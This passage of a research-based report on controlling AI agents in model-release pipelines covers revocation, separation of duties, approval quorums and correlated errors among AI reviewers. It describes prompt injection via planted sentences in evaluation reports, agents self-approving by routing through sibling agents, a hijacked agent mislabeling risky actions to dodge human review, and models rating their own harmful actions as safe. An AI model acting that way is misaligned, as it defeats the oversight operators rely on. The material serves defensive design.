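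Macaroons are harder to revoke because the issuer doesn't know who holds the narrowed copies. Every copy keeps the original identifier, so a service can refuse them all at once, but someone first has to notify every service that accepts them. South calls revocation in these systems largely unsolved and recommends limiting both a credential's lifetime and the number of operations it permits.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulates limits on how long a credential lasts and on how many operations it allows. In one scenario, ten agents work in a chain three levels deep, each acts in half of the time steps, and a revocation message takes ten steps to arrive. The agents kept operating while the revocation spread. The settings imply about 50 operations during the delay (10 × 0.5 × 10), though the number varied between runs, partly because some agents had already used up their allowance. In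 another scenario, a single agent performs 100 operations per step. A credential that lasts 60 steps would let it perform 6,000 operations, whereas one limited to 50 operations would stop it at 50 even if the revocation never arrived. The agent's speed is an assumption, but limiting the number of operations has the same advantage for any agent fast enough to do harm before its token expires. A sensible limit for a credential used to deploy a model is one operation.

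### Which agents should lose access

A company also has to decide how far down the chain a withdrawal should reach. Suppose a nightly evaluation agent uses the packaging agent too. If Ana withdraws only the release agent's authority, the packaging agent should go on working for the evaluation agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as an arrow in a graph that starts from the original sources of authority. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one unbroken path still leads to it. Withdrawing a delegation *e* from the graph *G* should therefore cut off exactly these agents:

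reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

Here reach(*G*) is the set of agents that have a path from a source, and the backslash means "except those in".

The researchers compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first cuts off the agent that received the withdrawn delegation and every agent below it. The second does the same but stops at the company's boundary. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and then replayed 1,960 withdrawals. The first simpler rule cut off the right agents in 35.7% of cases. It wrongly cut off the shared agent in all 320 cases they selected in which another grant survived. The second cut off the right agents in 49.0% of cases, and it missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached another company.

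The 100% failure rates follow from how the researchers defined the rules, and the researchers also designed the workflows, so the rates are little evidence of how often real companies would have this problem. Their survey of 28 independent LangGraph applications is better evidence that shared agents are common. Of the 47 workflow graphs they extracted, 31 contained an agent or step with more than one predecessor, although a link in a program's control flow does not necessarily grant authority.

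A system that checks simultaneous withdrawals one at a time can fail to cut off agents that should lose access. If the release agent and the evaluation agent both lose the right to use the packaging agent, the system checks each withdrawal, finds that the other grant still supports the packaging agent, and cuts off nobody. In random graphs, this method missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets of withdrawals tested. The error is most likely to matter during an incident, when a security team revokes many grants together.

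Computing the correct set took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, but Liu and colleagues did not study how quickly the revocation reaches the services that must enforce it.

### Work that is already in a queue

Even if every token in the chain stops working immediately, an operation that no longer needs a token can still run. For example, the packaging agent might have queued a deployment at 09:02 to run at 09:20. If the queue's worker doesn't check Ana's approval again, the deployment will go ahead after her agents have stopped and their tokens have expired.

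Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to confirm that a withdrawn approval can no longer cause new effects. Their method first retires the approval in a central record, so no one can issue further authority under it. Each service then installs a "fence", a check that runs as an operation takes effect and rejects it if it relies on the retired approval. Finally, a coordinator accounts for messages still traveling between services. The result is "quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. If a service doesn't respond, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

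Under their rule for shared agents, the packaging agent may continue under the evaluation agent's grant, but it must explicitly switch each piece of continuing work to that grant. Without this safeguard, which the graph alone doesn't provide, the agent could finish Ana's canceled deployment under authority it received for something else.

In the paper's tests, two runs that only canceled the task and one that only retired the approval still let a scheduled operation through. Two runs that also used fences blocked it, as did one run with a restart and one with an outdated process. All 17 tests gave the expected outcome, but the suite was small and included no real outside services. Every service in the chain must also cooperate for the method to work. If an outside service offers no status check, fence, expiry or final receipt, the company can't prove that its work has stopped. For its own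 deployment service, the company can get much of the benefit by having the queue's worker check Ana's approval immediately before deploying.

### Valid authority for the wrong purpose

Zhou and Zhang distinguish whether a policy expresses what the user meant to delegate from whether the agents stayed within that policy. A valid chain of tokens helps answer only the second question. It shows that Ana gave authority to the release agent and that the release agent passed some of it to the packaging agent.

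If a planted sentence in an evaluation report leads the release agent to request the wrong model, every exchange will still succeed. The packaging agent's place in the chain doesn't mean it reviewed the request. Nagabhushanaradhya's format has a field for the purpose of a delegation, but a registry can't determine from that text whether the request serves that purpose. A transaction token would help if Ana's request had fixed the model version before the release agent read the report. If the release agent supplies the version afterwards, the token will protect the attacker's choice from alteration until it reaches the deployment service.

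## Separation of duties: definitions, models and quorums

Limits on tokens can't stop a rightful holder from using a token for a harmful operation it permits. If a planted sentence leads the release agent to choose a model that failed its safety tests, the agent can deploy that model with a token that passes every check.

Ana could do the same harm on purpose or by typing the wrong version number. A finer scope would help only if the company could specify in advance which deployments are harmful. Otherwise, it can still require a second party to take part.

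### What the term means

*Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) defines separation of duty as a principle for policies that make two or more people responsible for completing a task or set of related tasks. Its standard example is a purchase order. Someone who both creates and approves orders can approve a phony one and keep the money. If different people handle the two steps, a fraudster needs an accomplice, which makes exposure more likely.

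*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* (Li, Tripunitara and Bizri) gives a more general version, in which completing a task of *n* steps must take at least *k* different users, where *k* is no larger than *n*.

Three other controls are easy to confuse with this one:

- Least privilege gives each actor only the permissions its job requires. If the release agent's job is to choose a model and deploy it, least privilege gives it both permissions. Separation of duties would change the job.
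- Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve an operation before it runs. It is one way to separate duties, but duties can also be separate without it, as when one engineer writes the safety tests and another runs them.
- After-the-fact review has someone read the logs later. It can discourage misuse and reveal a bad deployment, but it can't recover model weights that have already left the company.

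### Four duties in a release

A release involves four duties: proposing it, approving it, executing it and recording what happened. Suppose the company assigns them as follows, with Marek, another engineer, as the approver.

| Duty | Who performs it | What that party must not be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | The release agent, for Ana | Approve the request |
| Approving | Marek | Change the request |
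| Executing | The deployment service | Deploy without an approval |
| Recording | A log that the security team runs | Propose, approve or deploy |

The arrangement works only if the deployment service itself checks for Marek's approval. If the release agent also holds a token that lets it write directly to the production machines, it can deploy without his approval.

The log has to be separate because anyone who can edit it can hide violations of the other rules. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards, similarly recommends that staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions.

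Some new designs for agents divide work in the same way. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents in which one party writes a program, a gate approves those exact bytes, and a different party runs them. In one example, a builder agent can't run what it has built, and the agent that runs the result can't change it. This pattern is optional in L3M, but some other divisions apply to every agent. For instance, an agent can grant permissions to agents it creates, but never to itself.

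### Where the idea comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes "separation of privilege" among its eight design principles. It credits Roger Needham with observing in 1973 that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust than one needing a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat it. A release can fail through an accident (Ana's typing error), deception (the hijacked agent) or a breach of trust (the malicious insider).

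David Clark and David Wilson gave a different reason for separation in 1987. Their subject was the integrity of commercial records. As Li and colleagues explain, a computer can check that its records agree with each other, but it usually has no sensors with which to check that they agree with the world. Clark and Wilson proposed to supply the missing evidence by dividing an operation into parts and giving each part to a different person. A purchase, for example, has four steps:

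1. ordering the goods;
2. recording the invoice and comparing it with the order;
3. verifying that the goods have arrived and match the invoice;
4. authorizing payment.

The deployment service can confirm that a test record is marked "passed" and has a valid signature, but it can't confirm that anyone tested the model properly. If the person who runs the tests is not the person who wants the release, a false record requires them to cooperate or one to deceive the other.

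Using four people for four steps may be excessive. Li and colleagues suggest that the purchase could require at least three people, provided that whoever orders the goods does not also authorize payment. Without this condition, one of the three could do both.

NIST's catalog implements the principle through two controls. AC-5, Separation of Duties, requires an organization to identify and document the duties that need separating, then set access permissions to match. AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, requires two authorized people for selected commands. The organization chooses which duties and commands are covered, so a company can meet the wording of both controls and still let one engineer copy model weights alone.

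NIST also warns that violations can span several systems. Ana might have no right to approve releases in the deployment service but administer the company's identity system, where she can add herself to the approvers group. An audit of either system alone would not reveal the problem.

### Static, dynamic and history-based separation

Simon and Zurko wrote their survey because the term had no single accepted meaning. The forms they collected differ in when the system applies the rule: when someone receives a role, when she starts using it, or when she acts on a particular item. (A role is a named set of permissions, such as "proposer" or "approver".)

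**Static separation** means that nobody may hold two conflicting roles at once. It is the easiest form to check, because the system only has to compare the two roles' member lists. Li and colleagues show how it can fail when someone changes jobs. After Bob orders some goods, the company replaces his permission to order with permission to authorize payments. He then authorizes payment for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. To prevent this, the company can cancel a person's open requests before changing their role, or keep a history of who started each request.

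Static separation also prevents a lot of legitimate work. Ana and Marek could not approve each other's releases, because each would permanently be either a proposer or an approver. Simon and Zurko consider this too rigid for real organizations.

**Dynamic separation**, in its simplest form, lets a person hold both roles but not use them at the same time. Ana can request a release while logged in as a proposer, log out, then log in as an approver and approve it. Li and colleagues conclude that such a rule doesn't enforce separation of duties. They see it as a form of least privilege, since it limits the permissions active in any one session. This gives some protection against malicious code, which can't use the approver role while Ana is working as a proposer but can once she logs in as an approver.

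**History-based separation** checks what each person has already done to an item. Ana may propose one release and approve another, but she may not propose and approve the same release. *ContextNest* (2026) applies such a rule to documents that AI agents use. In its governed mode, the author of a version can't publish it, even if she has a reviewer's rights. The system enforces this in the programming interface that changes a document's status rather than in the web page that people see, so the rule also applies to agents that call the interface without opening the page.

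History-based separation can fail if the company defines the item too narrowly. Suppose Ana lowers the pass mark for a safety test. Marek then proposes releasing a model that passes only because of the new mark, and Ana approves the release. The system allows her approval because it records her two actions on different items, a test and a release. Simon and Zurko's definition covers "the same target or collection of targets", so applying it would block Ana's approval if the company treated a release and its tests as one collection.

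The rule must also specify which steps a person may not combine. Simon and Zurko prohibit one person from performing *all* the actions in a task. This prohibition is enough for a purchase order with two steps. In a release with four duties, Ana could propose and approve the same model without violating it if the deployment service executed the release and another system recorded it. The company has to state separately that the proposer and the approver must be different people.

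| Form | Rule | A case it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may hold both roles | Ana proposes a release, changes roles and approves it |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody may use both roles at once | Ana proposes it in one session and approves it in the next |
| History-based | Nobody may do both steps on the same item | Ana changes a test, then approves a release that depends on it |

Buyers of security software should check what a product means by "dynamic" separation of duties. Li and colleagues point out that in the American standard for role-based access control, the word refers to limits on which roles a user can have active at the same time, whereas other authors use it for rules based on what each person has already done to an item. If a company needs history-based rules but buys a product that only limits simultaneous roles, an employee can log in again under another role and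 approve their own release.

The order of the steps can also matter. An approval should count only if it comes after a complete proposal. Otherwise, Marek might approve a form before Ana has entered the version number. (Whether she can change the number afterwards depends on what his approval covers.) When a policy requires two approvals, either can come first. Simon and Zurko add a separate final step to such a policy so that nobody ships an order with only one approval. They let anyone on either team perform that step, including the person who created the order, because three people have already taken part. The release agent could likewise send the final deploy command, provided the deployment service first confirms both approvals.

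### Checking who can complete a task

Li and colleagues distinguish the policy, which sets how many people a task must require, from the mechanisms that enforce it, such as a ban on holding two roles. A company can enforce the mechanism and still violate the policy. If an administrator assigns every permission needed for a release to the role of "release manager", one person in that role can complete the release alone, even if the company bans combining it with other roles.

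They define the policy by the permissions a task needs, {*p*₁, ..., *p*ₙ}, and the smallest number of people who should be able to complete it, *k*. The company's current settings are safe if no group of *k* − 1 people has all *n* permissions between them.

In one example, the policy requires three people for a purchase. Alice can confirm that goods have arrived and authorize payment, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. Neither can make a purchase alone, so checking each employee separately would find no problem. But together they have all four permissions, so two people can complete a purchase, which violates the policy.

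The check takes longer as *k* grows. In a company with 1,000 people and agents, requiring two parties means examining 1,000 individual sets of permissions, requiring three means examining 499,500 pairs, and requiring four means examining about 166 million groups of three. Li and colleagues prove that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for high-impact AI operations, because most policies would require two or three parties and a computer can examine half a million pairs quickly.

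A company should repeat the check whenever it changes a role. It should also treat anyone who can grant a permission as having that permission. Otherwise the check would clear Ana, who doesn't have permission to approve releases but can grant it to herself.

### Quorum arithmetic

If Marek is the only approver, releases stop when he is on vacation. The company can instead name *n* approvers and require approval from any *k* of them, which is called a *k*-of-*n* rule.

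Suppose an attacker already controls the release agent and needs the approvals. Let *p* be the chance that he can get an approval from any given approver, whether by stealing a credential, bribing the person or deceiving her. If these chances are independent, he succeeds with probability

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* approvers from *n*.

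With *p* at 5%, the probability that both approvers are compromised under a 2-of-2 rule is 0.05², or 0.25%. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two approvers can be compromised in three ways, each with probability 0.05² × 0.95, and all three can be compromised with probability 0.05³. The total is 0.73%.

The same formula gives the chance that enough approvers respond in time. The last column below assumes each approver independently has an 80% chance of responding within an hour.

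| Rule | Attacker gets enough approvals | Enough approvers answer within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 64% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 90% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94% |

If the number of required approvals stays at two, each extra approver makes delays less likely but gives an attacker another person to try. With eight approvers, the attacker's chance of success reaches 5.7%, higher than with a single designated approver. With 20, it is 26%. If any two of a company's 20 senior engineers can approve a release, an attacker can target the two weakest, so the rule is less strict than the company may believe.

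Raising the threshold along with the pool avoids this. The 3 of 5 rule is better than 2 of 3 in both columns, but each release takes one more person's time.

The pool of approvers may also shrink when proposers can't approve their own releases. If Ana is one of three approvers and proposes a release, the 2-of-3 quorum becomes 2 of 2, and the chance of an answer within an hour drops from 90% to 64%.

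#### When approvers fail together

The least realistic assumption is that approvers are compromised independently. They may use the same model of laptop, log in through the same identity provider and receive the same convincing email. If there is an additional 1% chance of an event that compromises all of them at once, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.25% to about 1.2% under 2 of 2, and from 0.12% to about 1.1% under 3 of 5. Adding approvers then reduces the risk very little, because most of it comes from what they share. AI models used as approvers may share mistakes in a similar way.

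One remedy is to draw the approvers from different groups. *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (Nash and Poland, 1990) examined a commercial product for protecting financial transactions. By Simon and Zurko's account, the system had two groups of authorizing officers with no members in common. Each day a manager chose one or two officers from each group, and every transaction needed approval from both groups. For a model release, the groups could be the safety team and the engineering team, which have different managers and look for different problems.

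#### Collusion

Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that two conspirators could not count on being assigned together. If two of five approvers are dishonest and the system picks a pair at random, it will pick both dishonest ones one time in ten. This protection fails if the requester can withdraw a request and resubmit it to get a new pair, because reaching the dishonest pair will then take only about ten attempts on average. The system should therefore keep the same pair when someone resubmits a request. NIST recommends a slower version of the same idea, rotating approval duty among staff.

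#### Refusals

A quorum rule must also specify what happens when an approver refuses. Suppose each approver independently overlooks the fault in 30% of bad releases. If the request goes to two people and both must approve it, 9% of bad releases get through. If the requester can instead take a refused request to the rest of a five-person pool until two people have approved it, 47% get through.

One refusal should therefore stop a request until someone resolves the objection. This lets a compromised approver block releases, and if each of five approvers has a 5% chance of being compromised, there is a 23% chance that at least one is. But a blocked release is visible and causes only delay, so the company can investigate it, whereas a bad release may go unnoticed for days.

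### One controller behind several accounts

These calculations are based on the number of people, but a deployment service can count only accounts. Saltzer and Schroeder define a "principal" as the entity that a system grants authorizations to and holds accountable. In most systems a principal is an account, and one person can have several. Simon and Zurko say that a company must separate duties between users, not just between principals, but they acknowledge that a system can't be certain it has linked all of one user's accounts. Administrators have to establish by other means which accounts belong to the same person.

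Suppose the pool for a 2-of-5 rule contains both Ana's ordinary account and her administrator account. An attacker who compromises Ana can give both approvals. The attacker's overall chance of success rises from 2.3% to 5.7%, even though the rule and the number of accounts have not changed.

An account that several people share causes the opposite problem. If the approvers all use one login called "release-approvals", Ana can propose a release under her own name and approve it through the shared account, and the history will show two different accounts.

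With agents, a company can make this mistake much more easily, because creating another agent takes minutes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an analysis which observes that people can't approve their own requests, whereas agents can do so "by routing through each other". Suppose the release agent sends its request to a review agent that Ana also set up. The two have separate names, keys and tokens, but several parties could act through both:

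- Ana, if she can edit the instructions of both agents;
- the operator, who configures the platform on which they run;
- malicious code in a runtime that the two agents share;
- the release agent itself, if it created the review agent and tells it what to do.

The token fields reveal some of these cases. If both agents act for Ana, their tokens have different actors but the same subject, so the deployment service should count distinct subjects. If each agent runs on its own account, the subjects differ too, and the tokens don't show that one operator controls both.

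A more reliable method is to list every person and program that can act through each approver account, including any that can log in to the account, reset its password, read its key or change the program that uses it. The company can then find the smallest group of these people and programs that could produce the required approvals. If that group has one member, the operation has no separation of duties, even if the quorum rule requires several approvals.

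In many companies, a single identity administrator can reset any employee's password and could therefore take over every approver's account. If an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising this administrator, even a 5 of 5 rule leaves him at least a 5% chance of success. Changes to approver accounts and to the approval rules therefore need dual authorization as well. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), two people with different jobs must sign each new policy, and the agents can't write to the policy store. An attacker who controls an agent would have to compromise two human identities to change the rules that apply to it, assuming that nobody can act as both signers.

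Two separate people may still use a device that an attacker controls. Simon and Zurko warn that an officer could unknowingly run malicious software that submits both approvals a policy requires. Their system, Adage, can require the officer to confirm each use of a powerful role through a "trusted path", a connection that other software can't imitate. A modern equivalent is a hardware key that signs only when its owner touches it. This prevents malware from approving a release without the owner's knowledge, but the malware can still show her the wrong release on the screen.

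### The objection of cost and delay

People often complain that separation of duties slows everything down, and for most of an agent's calls they are right. For example, an agent might delete temporary files 50,000 times a year, with an expected yearly loss of $1,000. If one person spent a minute approving each deletion, the work would take 833 hours and, at $150 an hour, cost $125,000.

By contrast, the company's 100 yearly deployments have an expected loss of $100,000 a year under the same invented figures. If two approvers spend 15 minutes each on every deployment, their 50 hours cost $7,500 a year, so the approvals pay for themselves if they prevent more than 7.5% of the expected loss. This calculation leaves out delays. Under a 2 of 3 rule with the response rates in the table, about ten deployments a year would wait more than an hour, which is tolerable for a planned release.

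Dual authorization is harder to apply in an emergency. If a deployed model starts giving customers dangerous instructions at 3 a.m., waiting for a second engineer could cause more harm than a careless decision by the first. NIST tells organizations to consider this risk before requiring dual authorization where safety depends on an immediate response.

Many emergencies call for stopping something, and a company can require fewer approvals for that. It could let one engineer take a model out of service or return to the last version that two people approved, while still requiring two people to deploy anything new. An attacker who compromised one engineer could then interrupt the service but could not release a model of their choice. The engineer should not be able to restore older versions alone, because the company may have withdrawn one of them for a safety fault.

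When one person must do something that normally takes two, NIST's catalog offers the audited override (AC-3(10)). The organization decides in advance who may bypass the control and under what conditions, and the system records each use. An attacker can also claim an emergency, so the override should alert every approver at once and permit only the operation at hand. The organization should also count overrides. If engineers use them for 30 of 100 deployments, nearly a third of its releases lack a second person's approval.

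Simon and Zurko warn that users who have to switch every role on and off by hand will look for ways around the procedure. They recommend explicit confirmation for especially powerful roles and automatic activation for the rest. The same reasoning supports requiring a second party only for a short list of high-impact operations. Engineers who have to approve dozens of harmless requests a day may start sharing an approver's login to save time, which would let one person approve anything.

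A very small company may not have enough people to separate duties fully. The documentation for the product that Nash and Poland studied suggested that in small companies, the manager who chose the officers could also serve as one. That keeps the business running, but it gives the manager a say in both who approves and what they approve. A company with two engineers could require both to approve copying weights (a 2 of 2 rule), since it rarely copies them and can postpone doing so. It could let one person approve deployments that it can reverse within minutes.

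## AI agents and people as the second party

A company with too few engineers for dual authorization could have a second AI agent approve what the release agent proposes. The second agent costs little and is available at any hour, but it adds protection only if it tends to catch the release agent's mistakes. The same is true of a person who approves requests all day based on summaries that the release agent wrote.

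### What has to differ

Suppose the company sets up a review agent that must approve each of the release agent's requests. Anything the two agents have in common gives them a way to fail together:

| What they share | How both can fail |
|---|---|
| Credentials | A thief who copies one key can both propose and approve |
| Instructions | The instructions omit a safety check, so neither agent makes it |
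| Input data | A planted sentence in an evaluation report hijacks both |
| Model | Both misread a test result in the same way |
| Operator | One administrator can reconfigure both |
| Power to change the rules | Either agent can remove the need for the other's approval |

Listing everyone who can act through each approver account reveals shared credentials, operators and powers, but not shared instructions, data or models. These can lead two agents to the same mistake even if no single person controls both. Tieman and Markou (2026) argue in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that a comparison of two agents should cover the whole configuration, including memory, tools and past interactions.

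Input data is the hardest to separate, because the review agent needs information about the release. It should read Ana's original request and get the test results from the evaluation store, without relying on the release agent's account of them.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer designed this way. In auto mode, a separate model called the classifier checks risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could bias the classifier toward approval, and tool output because it could contain planted instructions. When engineers put this material back, the classifier did worse on a test set of unauthorized actions. But without it, if the user never named a job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the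 agent looked up from one it made up.

Delegation can also hide the original request. When Claude Code gives a task to a sub-agent, Claude Code's instruction replaces the user's message, so every task looks authorized from inside the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier at the handoff, where it can compare the task with the user's request. Similarly, a reviewer for the packaging agent would need both Ana's request and the release agent's instructions.

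### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Suppose two checkers each miss a bad request with probability *p*. Let *X*₁ be 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 otherwise, and define *X*₂ the same way for the second. Each variable has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*).

The chance that both miss is the mean of *X*₁*X*₂, which equals the product of the two means plus the covariance. The covariance is the correlation *r* multiplied by both standard deviations, or *r* *p*(1 − *p*). Therefore:

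**P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)**

For *p* = 10%:

| Correlation | Both miss | Bad requests approved per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Dividing the formula by *p* gives the chance that the second checker misses a bad request the first has missed, *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). If each checker catches 90% of all bad requests and the correlation *r* is 0.5, this chance is 55%, so the second checker would catch only 45% of the bad requests the first missed.

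Better checkers don't fully make up for the correlation. If both miss rates fall to 5% and *r* stays at 0.5, 2.6% of bad requests get past both, compared with 1% for two independent checkers that each miss 10%.

When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

A company can estimate the correlation *r* by sending planted bad requests to both checkers. If each checker misses 10 out of 100, and five of those requests are missed by both, *r* is (0.05 − 0.01) / 0.09, or about 0.44. The defense may be weaker against an attacker than this figure suggests, because he can look for requests that fool both checkers.

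### Correlations between language models

Most experiments on shared errors have models answer test questions or choose between two answers, which is simpler than approving a release. Their results still give some idea of how large *r* might be.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs where the correct choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

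These models come from three companies, so choosing the second model from another provider may add little independence. When the researchers included three Google Gemini models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 among the Gemini models.

Capability made more difference. Five small models with publicly available weights were right 66% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors and those of the leading models was 0.07. By the formula, two leading models with 8% error rates and a correlation of 0.56 would both be wrong on 4.8% of pairs, compared with 3.6% for a leading model and a small one with error rates of 8% and 34%. If both models must approve a request, pairing a leading model with a much weaker one might therefore let fewer bad requests through than pairing two leading models. It would also refuse many good requests,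 so it only suits operations rare enough for a person to review every refusal.

Adding more models helps less than it would if their votes were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391. Under a standard formula, *k* votes with an average correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent votes, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

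All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the nine agreed unanimously, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Changing the prompts or having the models reason step by step did not remove the problem. The panel included GPT-4o and other older models, but Hossain and colleagues found a higher correlation among much newer ones.

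*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this. The study analyzed more than 350 models and found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they had different makers and designs. This suggests that better models will make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third by chance. This figure can't serve as *r*, because it only covers questions that both models got wrong.

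A company could choose a second model by measuring how differently the candidates write. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models using a compression program, which shrinks two texts further when they share patterns. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 for shared failures beyond chance on other tests, while the most different pairs scored 0.086. Comparing the meanings of the models' answers did not show this pattern. The association is modest, and they tested models without tools or memory, so their method is better for narrowing down candidates than for certifying independence.

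### Models that review their own work

Companies often have the same model write a change and then judge it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Attribution Bias* that the judgment depends on the conversation in which the model makes it. They had ten models rate code and computer actions, either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one where the user presented them.

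In a test with code patches, a model rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time when it rated them in a new conversation. The figure fell to 92% when it rated each patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, staying in the original conversation made a model five times as likely to approve a patch in which it had followed planted instructions. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 in the original one.

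Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference by itself, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias was weaker when another model had produced the action. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of examples may therefore overestimate how well the reviewer will judge its own work.

Starting the review in a new conversation is an easy fix for this bias, but the reviewer still has the author's blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, measured how much a different model adds. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in new sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the same model and one by a different model found 56.7%.

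The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage may have come from a stronger reviewer rather than the difference between models. Unlike Khullar and colleagues, Song found no significant gain from moving a review to a new session. The experiments measured different things, since Song asked for lists of errors rather than ratings. Many of Song's same-model records also can't be checked against the original output. The mixed pair still missed 43% of the errors, too many for a company to rely on it alone for a high-impact operation.

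*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the outcome depended heavily on which model reviewed the code. Two coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | Codex reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% pass | 91.4% | 82.8% |
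| Codex | 71.6% pass | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Codex fixed three of Claude's failed programs but broke 13 that had worked. A reviewer that could only approve or refuse would not have broken them, though it might have refused some. This is a practical reason, in addition to the security one, to keep approvers from changing a request.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise companies to separate duties among agents by defining roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire.

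The agencies don't define these roles, but the names suggest how the company might divide a release. A Reader reads the evaluation reports but can't act. An Orchestrator plans the work, and an Actuator sends the deployment request without reading the reports. A sentence planted in a report then reaches only the Reader, which can't deploy anything. The Reader could still pass on the wrong model version, so the deployment service has to check that version against the evaluation store.

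The guidance recommends approval from multiple agents for moderate-stakes actions and, for high-stakes actions, a person's approval as well. It lists system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as examples of actions that warrant human review. It also advises holding any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.

The agencies say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. If the release agent could classify its own requests, a hijacked agent could label a dangerous deployment as moderate and avoid human review. The company should put the rule in the deployment service, for example by requiring a person to approve every new model that customers will use.

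The guidance doesn't specify how many agents must approve a moderate-stakes action or how they must differ. Three judges with the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, according to the formula for equivalent votes. A company could therefore follow the guidance and gain very little from its second and third agents.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice is consistent with an approval rule for high-stakes actions if the rule is a backstop, since the agencies also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from taking riskier actions on its own. Companies whose agents already deploy models or move money are going beyond the recommended use, even if a person approves each action.

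### Approval fatigue

A person brings knowledge and loyalties that a model lacks, but may approve requests without examining them. South warns that users will face thousands of authorization requests as agents spread and will start approving them by reflex.

Claude Code provides some of the few published figures on how often users approve an agent's actions. By default, it used to ask the user to approve every file change and shell command, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. When Anthropic explained how it built auto mode, it reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97%.

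A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random will approve 97% and catch 3% of the dangerous ones. A company has to know how many of the dangerous prompts people approve to tell careful approval from reflex.

Other figures make it likely that many of the approvals were reflexive. Nearly half of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. A plan may be easier to judge than a single command, although users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous.

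Anthropic tested the question more directly with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know that the study was measuring their approvals. They refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's totals imply this breakdown:

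| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

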